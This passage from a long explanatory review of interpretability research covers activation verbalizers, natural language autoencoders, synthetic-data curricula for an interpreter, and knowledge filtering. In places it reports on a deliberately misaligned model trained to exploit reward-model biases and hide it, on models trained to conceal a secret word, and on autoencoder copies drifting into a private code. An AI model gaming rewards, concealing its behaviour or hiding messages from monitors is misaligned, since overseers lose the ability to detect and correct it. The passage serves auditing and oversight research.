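In their next experiments, Li and colleagues gave the target model knowledge that the verbalizer lacked. They invented people, each with a country and a favourite food, drink, sport, type of music and board game. They trained the target, a Llama model, on biographies of these people and interviews with them, then asked a verbalizer without that training to read the details from the target's activations.

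In the easiest version, people's details matched what their names suggested, such as Japan for a Japanese name. LatentQA named the right country 72% of the time, but a model that saw only the text and had no knowledge of these people managed 36%, so many countries could be guessed from names alone. When Li and colleagues shuffled the details among the people and trained a new target on them, LatentQA fell to 3% on countries and at most 8% on any other detail. Its answers matched the original details better than the shuffled ones the target had learned, which suggests it was guessing from the names.

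In the hardest version, the details were also invented, and both methods scored zero on all six questions. The verbalizer may have failed only because it had no words for the invented answers, but this is less likely given that LatentQA also failed on the shuffled version, where the answers were real foods and countries.

The verbalizer's own knowledge turned out to matter a great deal. Li and colleagues made a larger set of 200 invented people, with at most ten possible answers to each question, and this time taught the verbalizer about them too. Then they did the reverse, using a verbalizer that had learned the facts to read a target that hadn't. These are the averages over the six questions, with the earlier result in the top row:

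| Which model had learned the facts | Patchscopes | LatentQA |
|---|---|---|
| Target only | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Target and verbalizer | 0.35 | 0.24 |
| Verbalizer only | 0.37 | 0.27 |

Both methods scored slightly higher in the bottom row, where only the verbalizer knew the facts, than when the target knew them too. A verbalizer that reported only what the target knew would have scored zero in that row.

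Guesswork probably explains much of this. With ten equally common answers, one guess is right 10% of the time, and at least one of four independent guesses is right 1 − 0.9<sup>4</sup> = 34% of the time. Patchscopes made one attempt per layer, so it could have reached 0.35 without any information about the individual people. Training on the facts also taught the verbalizer which answers were possible, and that alone would have raised its score above zero. The results are good evidence that these verbalizers weren't reading facts stored in the target, but weaker evidence that they were recalling the right facts about each person.

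Li and colleagues also trained a probe on the target's activations for 160 of the people and tested it on the other 40. It averaged 0.25, about the same as LatentQA. The probe had no world knowledge and was not trained on the 40 people, so if guessing would have scored about 0.10, the rest must have come from the activations. Somebody had to supply labelled examples to train it. But the result is encouraging for an interpreter without world knowledge, because it means that a very simple program can extract some facts from a network without already containing them.

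A more basic reason why the verbalizers did badly may be that many of the activations they received didn't yet contain the answer. According to *Plato's Key* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026), language models seem to recall facts in two steps. The early and middle layers build up an activation that identifies the subject, such as France, and later layers use it as a key to look up the answer in the weights. Li and colleagues took activations from the first 15 layers, so many of them may have identified a person but not yet that person's favourite drink. A verbalizer given such an activation would use it to look up the drink in its own weights, and would get its own answer or none.

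### Knowing the facts but not the coordinates

A verbalizer can also fail when it has learned all the facts. Li and colleagues used LatentQA to train a Ministral verbalizer to read Llama's activations. It scored 0.00 on questions about currencies. A Llama verbalizer scored 0.79 averaged over 15 layers, and 0.78 on the single layer used with Ministral. Averaged over all six kinds of question, the Llama verbalizer scored 0.64 and the Ministral verbalizer scored 0.08.

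Ministral named 85% of the currencies when it could read the text, so it had the knowledge it needed. But it couldn't interpret the numbers Llama uses to represent things, and there is no reason to expect two separately trained models to use the same ones. Ministral had been trained on Llama's activations, but evidently not enough.

Converting between coordinates may be easier than this suggests. Cheng and colleagues tried it on 12 language models from eight families, using only a rotation and a change of scale:

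converted activation = recipient's average + s × R × (donor's activation − donor's average)

Here R is the rotation and s is the scale. Suppose activations had only two numbers. Measured from each model's own average, France is at (2, 0) and Germany at (0, 1) in the donor, while France is at (0, 4) and Germany at (−2, 0) in the recipient. Rotating the donor's points a quarter turn anticlockwise and then doubling them gives the recipient's points. Spain is at (1, 3) in the donor, so the same conversion predicts (−6, 2) in the recipient.

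To test a conversion, Cheng and colleagues gave the recipient a prompt such as "The capital of Germany is" and replaced its activation at "Germany" with the donor's converted activation for "France". The swap succeeded if the recipient then answered "Paris". For the median pair of models, swaps succeeded 41% of the time. Using the recipient's own activations succeeded only 55% of the time, so the conversion kept most of the achievable success rate. Random rotations and other controls succeeded at most 2.2% of the time. From Llama 3.1 to Mistral-7B, an older relative of Ministral, the success rate was 34% with converted activations and 44% with Mistral's own.

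But the fact itself comes from the recipient. The donor's activation identifies France, and the recipient retrieves "Paris" from its own weights. Cheng and colleagues also fitted each rotation using facts that both models could already recall. A model with no knowledge of France would have no representation of it to align with the donor's activation, and couldn't retrieve its capital.

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, give a better idea of how much coordinates matter compared with general ability. They trained several models to describe features of the 8-billion-weight Llama, using labels from Neuronpedia. Each model received a feature's direction as input. The first column shows how closely the descriptions matched the existing labels, as judged by another language model. The second shows how well descriptions of whole activations,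 which the models hadn't been trained to describe, predicted similar activations in other texts. Both scores are out of 100.

| Method | Features | Whole activations |
|---|---|---|
| The same Llama, 8 billion weights | 76 | 50 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion weights | 70 | 21 |
| Llama, 70 billion weights | 64 | 13 |
| Llama, 70 billion weights, coordinates aligned first | 74 | 34 |
| Copy the label of the most similar known feature | 59 | 39 |

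The largest model almost certainly has the most world knowledge, but it did worst of the trained models until Li, Guo and colleagues aligned its coordinates with the target's. The alignment closed about five-sixths of its gap with the smaller Llama on features, and somewhat more than half of the gap on whole activations.

The last row is the most interesting one for building an interpreter without world knowledge. This method finds the labelled feature whose direction is closest to the new one and repeats its label, without using the label's meaning. It still beat Qwen and the aligned 70-billion-weight Llama on whole activations. But it needs many labelled examples, and the smaller Llama did about as well with 0.8% as many.

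Li, Guo and colleagues describe their results as evidence that models have privileged access to themselves. The smaller Llama also did better than other models at predicting what would happen if researchers swapped one of its activations or removed words from its input. But an older version of the same model and a chat version described its features just as well, so being similar to the target seems to be enough. These results don't show that models can observe their own thoughts. In *LLM Introspection*, Shiller (2026) reviews a year of research on whether models notice concepts that researchers insert into their activations. Shiller calls the results "fairly messy" and concludes that other factors can account for much of the apparent introspection.

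### Recovering what the text doesn't reveal

Other verbalizers have done better than those in Li and colleagues' experiments. Karvonen and colleagues introduced Activation Oracles in 2025. Each oracle is a copy of its target with some extra training in answering questions about activations. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (Bersia and Gaintseva, 2026) reports that Karvonen and colleagues found oracles could recover information that fine-tuning had added to a target, even when the target's input text didn't contain it.

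Bersia and Gaintseva trained copies of Qwen3 to play a game in which each copy had a secret word, such as "leaf" or "moon", and gave clues without saying it. An oracle trained only on the original Qwen3 named the secret word exactly in 93% of tests when a copy was giving a clue. Anyone reading the clues could work out the word, so they also had the copies write uninformative text. The oracle still did well with copies that had learned to cooperate with the other player, but did less well with copies that had learned to refuse questions about the secret.

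The tasks are quite different, which may explain why this result doesn't match the zeros for invented people. The oracle had already learned the word "leaf" and only had to detect that this target was using it. Training had also focused each target on a single word, which left a trace in its activations on almost any topic. Li and colleagues' target had to store details about many people and may have retrieved them only when it needed them. So a verbalizer can recover privileged information about a concept that is active in the target at the time, which is useful for finding out what a chatbot is concealing, but the verbalizer must already have learned the concept.

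### Natural language autoencoders

LatentQA and Activation Oracles learn from questions with known answers, so researchers have to know what some activations contain before they can train a verbalizer. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, found a way round this. They train two copies of the target together. One is a verbalizer, which turns an activation into a few short paragraphs. The other is a reconstructor, which tries to recover the activation from those paragraphs alone. Training aims to make this as small as possible:

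average of (distance between the original and reconstructed activations)²

Suppose the original activation is (0.6, 0.8). The reconstructor produces (0.6, 0.7) from one description, a squared error of 0.01, and (0.8, 0.6) from another, a squared error of 0.08. Training makes the verbalizer more likely to write descriptions like the one with the smaller error, and adjusts the reconstructor to bring its outputs closer to the original activations.

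Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measure progress by comparing the average error with the error from always guessing the average activation. If these errors are 0.15 and 0.5, the descriptions have captured 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 70% of the variation. Their finished systems captured 60–80%.

This objective doesn't require the descriptions to be true or even readable. The two copies could invent a private code, and in some early runs the text became garbled while the reconstructions improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first train both copies on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, so that the descriptions start out in ordinary English. They found little sign of a code afterwards, since paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French made the reconstructions only slightly worse.

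The descriptions contain many false details. For a text about historical records of Korea's Joseon dynasty, one description gave the correct topic but named a source that the text didn't mention. A verbalizer would make mistakes like this if it identified the general subject and filled in the rest from its own knowledge. A verbalizer without knowledge of Korea would avoid this mistake but couldn't name the topic. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend trusting broad themes over details, and giving more weight to claims that recur in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens.

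Some of the descriptions have given researchers information that wasn't in the text. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 occasionally answered English prompts in Russian. In one such case, the descriptions mentioned Russian well before the reply began, and before any plausible hint of it in the prompt. The model seemed to be treating the user as a Russian speaker despite the English prompt. This led researchers to look for and find training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in its original language.

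Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also checked whether descriptions corresponded to something the model was using. When Claude was about to write a line rhyming with "grab it", the description mentioned a rabbit. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and made related edits. They then reconstructed activations from the original and edited descriptions, and added the difference to Claude's real activation. This changed the rhyme about half the time. A description unrelated to Claude's plans would be unlikely to have this effect.

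Their most demanding test was an audit of a deliberately misaligned model. Researchers had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 on documents about a fictional Oxford study that listed 52 biases in the reward models that score AI answers during training. They then taught it to exploit 47 of these biases and hide what it was doing. For example, it put chocolate in recipes because, according to the fictional study, reward models give such recipes higher scores.

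An AI investigator had to discover why the model behaved this way. It could succeed without seeing any of the model's training data when it had a natural language autoencoder. Features from sparse dictionary learning didn't reliably help. In a typical success, the investigator asked the model for a recipe, noticed that it included chocolate, and found that the autoencoder's verbalizer described this behaviour as a known reward-model bias. Some descriptions named the Oxford study.

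The autoencoder's own training data contained nothing about the study, but its verbalizer began as a copy of the misaligned model, so it already had that model's knowledge of the study and shared its coordinates. The audit therefore shows that the tool is useful, but not that it can interpret activations encoding knowledge it lacks. This may not matter to an auditor inside an AI company, which can always make another copy of the target model. But it is a serious problem for an interpreter meant to lack general world knowledge, because a copy of a chatbot has all of the chatbot's knowledge.

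Natural language autoencoders are also limited to describing what an activation contains at one point. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say the method currently gives no insight into the algorithms a model uses, so an interpreter would still need other methods to explain those.

### When practice makes reading worse

One might expect an oracle to get better at reading a particular target if it trains on that target's activations. Bersia and Gaintseva found that it can get worse in a very specific way. They compared three kinds of oracle on the cooperative word-game targets that had trained only on the game:

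| The oracle practised on | Secret word named exactly |
|---|---|
| The original Qwen3, which had no secret | 94% |
| A target with a different secret word | 71% |
| A target with the same secret word | 35% |

An oracle trained on the "leaf" target was bad at reporting "leaf" but much better at reporting "moon". An oracle trained on the "moon" target showed the opposite pattern, even when both words were hidden in the same target. With targets that had learned to refuse, all the oracles did worse and the differences between them were smaller.

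A probe could still find the secret word in an oracle's own activations, but the later layers made the oracle less likely to say it. When Bersia and Gaintseva removed the effects of oracle training from layers 18 to 23, the word became more likely again. One plausible explanation is that "leaf" was present in nearly all the training activations, whatever the question, so it never helped the oracle choose an answer and the oracle learned to ignore it.

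These oracles had already learned the word "leaf", and they were built from the same model as their targets, so a lack of facts or a mismatch in coordinates can't easily explain why they failed. Instead, they had become worse at reading activations. An interpreter trained on a narrow range of networks could get worse in the same way. If all those networks had the same flaw, it might learn to ignore that flaw. So far, Bersia and Gaintseva have shown the effect in only one 8-billion-weight model with a handful of secret words.

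Some researchers want to train systems specifically to read activations. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* proposes "specialized, superhuman interpretability assistants" as an alternative to superhuman general AI. Its example is a system that learns to predict a model's behaviour from the model's activations. One part compresses the activations into a short list of concepts, and another answers questions using only that list, so people can inspect what the answer was based on. However, the system learns from the model's activations and outputs on web text, so its training data contains a lot of world knowledge.

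In *Foundation Models for Oversight*, Steinhardt (2026) plans to train a model on many experiments on the model it will oversee, then reward it for answering checkable questions correctly. The training on experiments could come before or after ordinary training on text. Starting with the experiments would be closer to building an interpreter without general world knowledge. But Steinhardt wants the system to answer questions such as whether a model treats users differently once it has guessed who they are, which would be hard without knowing something about people.

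### Can a weaker model read a stronger one?

If reading activations were a skill completely separate from general world knowledge, a small specialist model should be able to interpret a much larger and more knowledgeable one. In *A Mechanistic Explanation for Why You Should Do Automated Interpretabiltiy* (29 November 2026), tsogt claimed that "weaker models can interpret larger models" and that the Platonic Representation Hypothesis is right.

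Cheng and colleagues' results support a limited version of this. When they converted activations from a Qwen model with 14 billion weights for use in one with 1.5 billion, the swap produced the intended answer 38% of the time, compared with 63% for the receiving model's own activations. The figures were 39% and 53% from a Gemma model with 27 billion weights to one with 9 billion, and 45% and 51% in the opposite direction. So small models can use the representations of larger ones, though they seem to lose more than large models do when using those of smaller ones.

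These tests used only facts that both models could recall, so they don't show whether a weaker model can interpret what only the stronger one knows. Li and colleagues' test with invented people comes closer to that case, and both verbalizers they tried scored zero. The target and verbalizer were the same size, so the failure came from missing knowledge rather than a difference in general ability. A weaker model might well be able to interpret the parts of a stronger one that deal with familiar things, but there is no good evidence yet that it can interpret the rest.

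If a small verbalizer reads a large model's activation and correctly states a fact it seemed not to know, the fact may still have come from the small model. Cheng and colleagues looked at facts that a model had stored but couldn't recall when asked. Giving it another model's converted activation for the subject of each fact recovered 18% of them.

### Telling the explanations apart

A verbalizer's success could come from having learned the same facts as the target, sharing its coordinates, or being good at reading activations. Most of the experiments above changed more than one of these at once, or didn't check whether the text alone was enough. Li and colleagues suggest finding inputs on which the target and verbalizer give different answers, then checking whether giving the verbalizer the target's activations changes its answer. Researchers could extend this idea to test each explanation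 separately.

The researchers would start with two copies of one model and teach them conflicting facts about the same invented people. Copy A might learn that Dana Orrell's favourite drink is tea, while copy B learns that it is coffee. They would choose each answer at random from four familiar drinks, making sure the two copies' answers differ. Both copies would then read the same sentence about Dana, so nobody could tell from the text which copy had read it. The researchers should first use a probe to confirm that the activations encode the drink, because a verbalizer can't recover information the activations don't contain.

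Now suppose that a verbalizer has learned A's facts. Its scores would depend on where its answers came from:

| Source of the answers | Score on copy A | Score on copy B |
|---|---|---|
| The verbalizer's own memory | 100% | 0% |
| Guesswork | 25% | 25% |
| The target's activations | 100% | 100% |

Testing on copy A alone couldn't distinguish a verbalizer that read the activations perfectly from one that ignored them and answered from memory. Researchers could test natural language autoencoders in a similar way, by giving the verbalizer from the misaligned Haiku the activations of an ordinary Haiku that had never trained on the fictional study. If the verbalizer still mentioned the study as often, it would be doing so from memory.

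Researchers could measure the effect of coordinates by applying a random rotation to the activations before the verbalizer receives them. The rotation loses no information, so if the score fell and then recovered when the researchers reversed the rotation, the verbalizer must have depended on familiar coordinates. To measure reading skill, they could compare verbalizers with and without training in answering questions about activations, using training material unrelated to the invented people. Testing every combination of known or unknown facts, familiar or rotated coordinates, and trained or untrained verbalizers would take eight set-ups, each tested on both copies.

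A further comparison would show whether a verbalizer needs world knowledge to read activations well. Researchers could add a verbalizer that had never learned what tea and coffee are, and compare it with an otherwise identical one that had ordinary world knowledge. Both would get activations for some of the people, labelled with a number from 1 to 4 for each person's drink, and would then have to give the right number for people they hadn't seen. If they scored equally well, the first would be missing only the names of the drinks.

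## Training reasoning skill on data that holds few facts

To build a verbalizer without general world knowledge, developers would have to train a capable model without ordinary text. It isn't obvious that this is possible, because language models usually learn to reason from the same text that gives them their facts. But some systems have become very good at one kind of reasoning using only computer-generated data.

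### Theorems from random diagrams

*Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* (Trinh, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes AlphaGeometry, a Google DeepMind system that proves theorems about points, lines and circles. The system combines a small language model with a program that applies fixed rules of deduction. When the program can't find a proof, the language model generates something to add to the diagram.

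Suppose sides AB and AC of a triangle are equal, and we want to prove that the angles at B and C are equal. The language model might add D, the midpoint of BC. Triangles ABD and ACD then have three matching sides, so their angles also match, including those at B and C. Finding a useful addition is the hard part, because there are infinitely many things one could add.

Trinh and colleagues generated the training data without any human proofs. A computer built nearly a billion random diagrams using steps such as taking a midpoint, and the deduction program worked out what followed from each. For every conclusion, the computer traced which parts of the diagram the proof had used. Some proofs relied on a point that wasn't in the theorem's statement, like D above. The computer moved such points from the problem into the proof, which gave the language model examples of useful additions. The final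 dataset had 100 million different theorems, and about 9 million of their proofs included an addition.

The language model has only 151 million weights and a vocabulary of 757 symbols. Trinh and colleagues tested the system on 30 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, using the same deduction program with different sources of suggestions:

| Source of suggestions | Problems solved |
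|---|---|
| None | 14 |
| GPT-4 | 15 |
| Rules of thumb written by people | 18 |
| AlphaGeometry's language model | 25 |

GPT-4 knew far more about the world, but its suggestions helped solve only one extra problem. The comparison shows that a model can learn this skill from data with almost no facts in it. It is nearly three years old, though, so it doesn't show what current language models can do.

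People still wrote AlphaGeometry's deduction rules, the language for describing diagrams and the list of ways to build them. They also translated the test problems into that language, which could express only 75% of the olympiad's geometry problems. According to *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, experts also translated five problems from the 2024 olympiad by hand for AlphaProof, a later Google DeepMind system for other kinds of mathematics. An interpreter without general world knowledge could still have the deduction rules, because they are formal knowledge. Translating the problems required knowledge of human language, but people did that before AlphaGeometry started work.

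### Tables from random causes

*Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model* (Hollmann, Müller and colleagues, 2025) presents TabPFN, a model that predicts missing values in tables, such as whether each borrower will repay a loan. TabPFN reads the whole table at once, including the rows with known answers, and predicts the missing ones without changing its weights, whereas people usually train a new model on each table.

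TabPFN learned to predict one column of a table from the others by training on about 130 million artificial tables. For each table, a computer drew a random diagram of causes and effects and fed random numbers in at the top. Each link transformed the numbers, for example with a small neural network or a decision tree, and added noise. The computer then picked some points in the diagram as columns and another as the column to predict. For example, a table might start each row with a random number x, set y to x² plus noise, and label the row "1" if y is more than 2. If the table shows only x and the label, TabPFN has to infer that large positive and large negative values of x both tend to get a 1.

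Hollmann and colleagues tested TabPFN on 29 real datasets with up to 10,000 rows. On each dataset, the best method scored 1 and the worst scored 0. TabPFN averaged 0.939, and CatBoost, the strongest conventional method, averaged 0.752. With tuned settings, TabPFN averaged 0.952 and CatBoost 0.822. The advantage may not hold everywhere. A 2026 study of medical data is titled *Established machine learning matches tabular foundation models in clinical predictions*.

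Real data played a small part in training TabPFN. Hollmann and colleagues chose the settings of their table generator by testing the resulting models on a separate collection of real tables. This gave TabPFN some information about what real tables tend to look like, but none about what their columns mean. For example, it can predict who will repay a loan without having learned what a loan is.

TabPFN is an encouraging precedent for an interpreter because a hidden mechanism generates each artificial table TabPFN trains on. However, it learns only to predict the mechanism's output, not to describe the mechanism.

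### Brackets before English

Interpretation also needs more general abilities, such as keeping track of several things at once, following a chain of steps and inferring a rule from examples. Researchers have tried to teach transformers these abilities by training them first on abstract data and then on text. In *Injecting structural hints*, Papadimitriou and Jurafsky (2023) trained transformers on formal languages (sets of strings defined by exact rules) and then on English, Japanese or Basque.

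In *Between Circuits and Chomsky* (2025), Hu, Petty and colleagues had the most success with strings of brackets such as ([{])}, in which every bracket must close but pairs can overlap. They trained a model with a billion weights on about 30 million tokens of brackets and then on English. It needed 1.10 billion tokens in total to predict English as well as an ordinary model did after 1.63 billion, or 33% fewer.

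The controls suggest that the benefit came from the rule itself. In smaller models, training first on random strings made later predictions of English worse. Strings that copied how often short runs of brackets occurred, but broke the rule, helped less than strings that followed it. Hu and colleagues also identified the half of a model's attention heads (the separate units in its attention layers) that mattered most for brackets. After training on English, that half predicted English better on its own than random halves did. But too much training on brackets was harmful.

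Cellular automata are another source of abstract data. *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (Lee, Han et al., 2026) uses grids of 144 cells, each in one of ten states. A small neural network with random weights computes each cell's next state from the states of the cells around it. Every training sequence comes from a different random network, so the model has to infer the rule from the grids it has already seen. Inferring the rule is similar to interpreting a network, although the model sees the network's behaviour and not its weights.

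Lee and colleagues trained models on 164 million tokens of this data before web text, mathematics or code. Perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next token, was about 4–6% lower in the larger models than without this first stage. Starting with the same amount of ordinary text helped less. The benefit for reasoning was small. The share of school mathematics problems solved at least once in 32 attempts rose from 36.6% to 37.9%, and scores on the programming test HumanEval showed no statistically significant gain.

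Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Pre-pretraining*, give good reasons to doubt even these gains. They repeated one of Lee and colleagues' experiments and found a 5.4% improvement. Then they rescaled some of the random initial weights. This alone improved the ordinary model by 9.0%, and training on automata first no longer made any difference. So the first stage may have been making up for poorly scaled initial weights.

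Stern and colleagues also compared models trained with equal amounts of computation. Models trained partly on brackets, automata or other abstract data never predicted text better than models trained only on text, even when there were only 100 million tokens of text, which had to be reused many times. Abstract data did help when it came with extra computation and there was very little text, but the benefit had disappeared by a billion tokens of text.

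A model can get better at reasoning without getting better at predicting text. In *Lasting Effects of Abstract Pretraining Beyond Perplexity*, Shinnick, Saratchandran and colleagues (2026) first trained small models to track a stack, a list where the last item added is the first removed. For example, adding A and B, removing one item and adding C leaves A and C. The models then trained on the usual amount of text and predicted it no better than models that had skipped the stack training. But after some practice on questions that need several facts, they scored up to 3.9 points higher out of 100. The gains were in questions where each step depends on the one before, such as finding a film's director and then that person's birthplace.

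The choice of abstract task mattered a lot. Models trained first on a queue, where the first item added is the first removed, did worse on the questions than models with no first stage. Training on the stack after the text, rather than before it, gave no benefit.

Shinnick and colleagues found that the benefit of training on the stack task lasted through billions of tokens of text, but Stern and colleagues found that models quickly lost the ability to do their abstract tasks once training switched to text. Both findings could be right if a model loses that ability but keeps some of the mechanisms it developed for the task. The stack result comes from models with at most 360 million weights, so it is weak evidence about larger ones.

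### Leaving out the text

In these experiments, everything the models could do with language still depended on the text they trained on later. An interpreter without world knowledge wouldn't get that training, so experiments that leave it out are more relevant.

In *Procedural Pretraining*, Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained very small transformers on abstract data and then directly on a different abstract task. Training first on brackets raised accuracy at looking up a value in a list of 30 labelled items from about 10% to 98%. When they shuffled the training sequences that had helped most, the benefit disappeared.

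They also tried a simpler cellular automaton, following Zhang and colleagues (2024). It is a row of 0s and 1s in which a cell becomes 0 if it and its two neighbours read 000, 100 or 111, and otherwise becomes 1. Learning to predict the next row raised accuracy from 76% to 91% on a kind of long addition, but lowered it from 83% to 77% on sorting.

Shinnick and colleagues' stack task also helped without any text. Small transformers trained on it learned to follow a chain of up to four links through a shuffled list almost perfectly, and learned faster than those trained on the other abstract tasks.

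So the gains can persist without broad training, at least in tiny models that are then trained on the new task. No one yet knows whether training on abstract data could give a large model reasoning as general as training on text does. Lee and colleagues hope eventually to do most training on abstract data and add a small, carefully chosen body of text to teach meaning.

Data without words can still contain facts about the world. *Structural priors for data-efficient language learning* (2026) uses piano music and protein sequences in a first stage of training. Davidad's octopuses would have neither, so an interpreter restricted to data they would have could train on sequences of brackets but not on the music or the proteins.

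### Programming without having heard of computers

Another approach is to train only on ordinary text that predates the subject in question. Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford trained talkie, a model with 13 billion weights, on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. They also trained a modern model on web text, with the same design and amount of computation, according to talkie-lm's *talkie 13b* page.

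*Introducing talkie* describes testing such pairs of models, of several sizes, on HumanEval. The models saw some example programs in the prompt and had 100 attempts at each problem. The old-text models did far worse than their twins but improved steadily with size, as The Decoder reports in *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks*. The programs they got right were mostly "one-line programs or small modifications", according to AI Beat (2026). For example, given a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places forward in the alphabet, the model wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus sign.

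It is impressive that a model with no knowledge of computers could do this. But the gap between the twins doesn't show how much world knowledge programming needs, because the modern twin had also seen a lot of code. Text quality could also contribute to the gap. AI Beat reports that models learn only about 30% as efficiently from raw machine-read scans of old documents as from human-transcribed text. A twin trained on modern text without any code would be a better comparison.

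Talkie also contains a great deal of knowledge about the world as it was in 1930. It is therefore evidence that a model can learn a skill from examples while lacking one related body of knowledge, but not that a model could learn the skill with no world knowledge.

Small models trained on artificial textbooks and exercises come closer to having skill without facts. Microsoft trained Phi-4, a model with 14 billion weights released in December 2024, largely on material written by other language models. It scored 80% on a set of competition mathematics problems but 3% on SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts. GPT-4o, a model from the same period, scored 75% on the mathematics problems and 39% on SimpleQA. Phi-4 scored low on SimpleQA partly because Microsoft trained it to decline questions it would probably get wrong.

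These results suggest that a model can be good at mathematics without recalling many obscure facts. But Phi-4 also scored 85% on a broad multiple-choice test of academic subjects, so it still had considerable general knowledge. The models that generated its training material had extensive world knowledge, and much of it would have ended up in that material.

### Which parts of interpretation are similar

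AlphaGeometry and TabPFN both had a computer that could generate as many problems as they needed and check every answer. Some interpretation tasks also have these advantages:

| Task | Can a computer generate examples? | Can a computer check answers? |
|---|---|---|
| Write the program that a compiled network runs | Yes | Yes, by running both |
| Predict what changing an activation will do | Yes | Yes, by changing it |
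| Find the parts that a behaviour depends on | Yes | Mostly, by disabling the others |
| Name the features of a chatbot | Only with human text | Only with a judge that knows the subject |
| Explain a mechanism clearly | Yes | No, readers have to judge |
| Choose which behaviour to investigate | No | No |

The first three tasks make up most of the work of finding and testing mechanisms, so a generated curriculum could plausibly cover them. The others need human text or human judgement.

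### A generated curriculum for interpretation

Trinh and colleagues say their method would need four things in any new field, namely a formal way to describe its objects, a random generator of starting points, an engine that works out what follows, and a way to trace each result back to what it depended on. Interpretation could have all four. A language like RASP can describe algorithms, and a computer can write random programs in it. The engine would run networks built from these programs and change their activations. Disabling parts one at a time would show which parts each output depended on.

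The computer could run routine experiments without help. When those weren't enough, the interpreter would learn to suggest the next experiment, as AlphaGeometry's language model suggests the next point.

The curriculum could start with networks compiled from random programs, like the ones Thurnherr and Riesen used. These are much tidier than trained networks, but a computer could hide their structure by mixing activations together and having the next layer undo the mixing. The features would no longer be in separate units, but the right answer would still be known.

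The next stage would use networks trained on the inputs and outputs of random programs. Nobody knows for certain which algorithm such a network has learned, because it may differ from the original program's, as it did in Huang and colleagues' sorting network. The computer would therefore have to mark the interpreter's predictions about experiments instead of its program. If 70 out of 100 changes to a network had no effect on its output, an interpreter that always predicted "no effect" would get 70 right, so the marking should allow for guesswork, as in the test for separation.

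Wrong explanations can pass this kind of test, as Wu and colleagues found with networks that combine shuffles. The curriculum should therefore favour experiments where rival explanations predict different results.

Later lessons could use networks that memorise invented facts, such as "item 417 has property 23". From these, an interpreter could learn how networks store and look up facts without learning any true ones. A computer could also generate artificial worlds with random causes and effects, like those used to generate TabPFN's tables, and describe them in invented languages. Networks trained on these descriptions would have to learn grammar and facts together, as language models do.

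Some of the artificial speakers could be mistaken or lie. The interpreter would then get practice at distinguishing what a network represents as true from what it outputs, which would be very useful for studying chatbots. But this would also begin to teach it about deception, which is part of what Kumar and Garrabrant wanted to keep from an AI.

The networks should vary in size, design and the flaws that developers plant in them. Otherwise the interpreter might learn to ignore a flaw that is always present, as Bersia and Gaintseva's oracles seem to have done with their secret words. Developers should also leave some kinds of network out of training to test whether the interpreter works on kinds it wasn't trained on.

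### Where the resemblance ends

Computing time would limit the size of the practice networks. Training a million of them on one processor would take about 1.9 years if each took a minute, which is easily feasible, but about 114,000 years if each took 1,000 hours. The interpreter would therefore train on many small networks and very few large ones, and would have to apply what it learned to networks far larger than nearly all of its examples.

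The generated worlds would also be too regular. Human text is full of exceptions, half-remembered facts, jokes and quotations, and a language model has to represent all of them. An artificial world contains only the kinds of irregularity its designers thought to include. Designers could adjust the generator until its networks resembled real language models in measurable ways, such as how many features are active at once. This would be like choosing TabPFN's settings using real tables, and would pass on only a few numbers about human text.

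However, training data can look suitable and still fail to teach the intended skill. The stack and queue tasks used exactly the same sequences of additions and removals, but only one of them helped. Developers would probably have to test the interpreter on real language models to find out which artificial worlds were useful.

A good test would compare how well three interpreters of the same size predict the results of the same experiments on a small language model. The first would train on the curriculum, the second on a control version with the answers shuffled between networks, and the third on ordinary text and then the curriculum. All three would receive the language model's activations and token numbers but no readable text. If the first did much better than the second, it would have learned something from the curriculum that applies to real models. Any gap between the first and the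 third would estimate how much the text had helped.

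## Removing knowledge by filtering and unlearning

Developers could also start with the broad training that already produces capable models and remove some of the knowledge. They can filter the text before training, control where in the network a topic is stored during training, or change the weights afterwards (unlearning). Most researchers working on this want to prevent misuse of models whose weights anyone can download, so they have mainly removed knowledge of biology and medicine.

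The usual test of removal is to train the model on the missing topic and measure how much training it needs to catch up with an ordinary model. The test matters for an interpreter even if nobody is trying to misuse it. Fast recovery suggests that the knowledge was in the weights all along. An interpreter also has to be trained to interpret, and that training could bring the knowledge back by accident.

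### Filtering whole documents

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep knowledge relevant to biological weapons out of models with 6.9 billion weights. They had a language model list the key terms in 24,453 documents on the subject, then searched all their training data for those terms. They kept the documents that contained fewer than two of the terms, about 92% of the total. The strict version of the filter discarded the rest. For the last stage of training, they also tried a more lenient version, in which a small classifier checked the flagged documents and kept nearly half of them. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used in training.

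Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the standard multiple-choice test of this knowledge, so O'Brien and colleagues dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also had the models rate each answer without seeing the others, and on this version the filtered models did no better than chance. The filtered models scored about the same as the unfiltered model on other academic subjects, common sense and reading comprehension.

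The filtered models also resisted 10,000 steps of retraining on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text, whereas earlier methods applied after training had failed within a few hundred steps. Retraining the filtered models on ordinary Wikipedia text brought back none of the knowledge, but the same text quickly undid circuit breaking, an unlearning method that scrambles a model's activations on the unwanted topic.

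Filters also discard a lot of harmless text. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) put the precision of O'Brien and colleagues' classifier at 44% in *Beyond Data Filtering*, so more than half of the documents the classifier flags are not about the topic.

### Filtering single tokens

A document about something else can still teach a model a little about the unwanted topic. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on English documents, but it could still produce some basic French because a few of those documents quoted French phrases. Removing every such document would discard a lot of good text.

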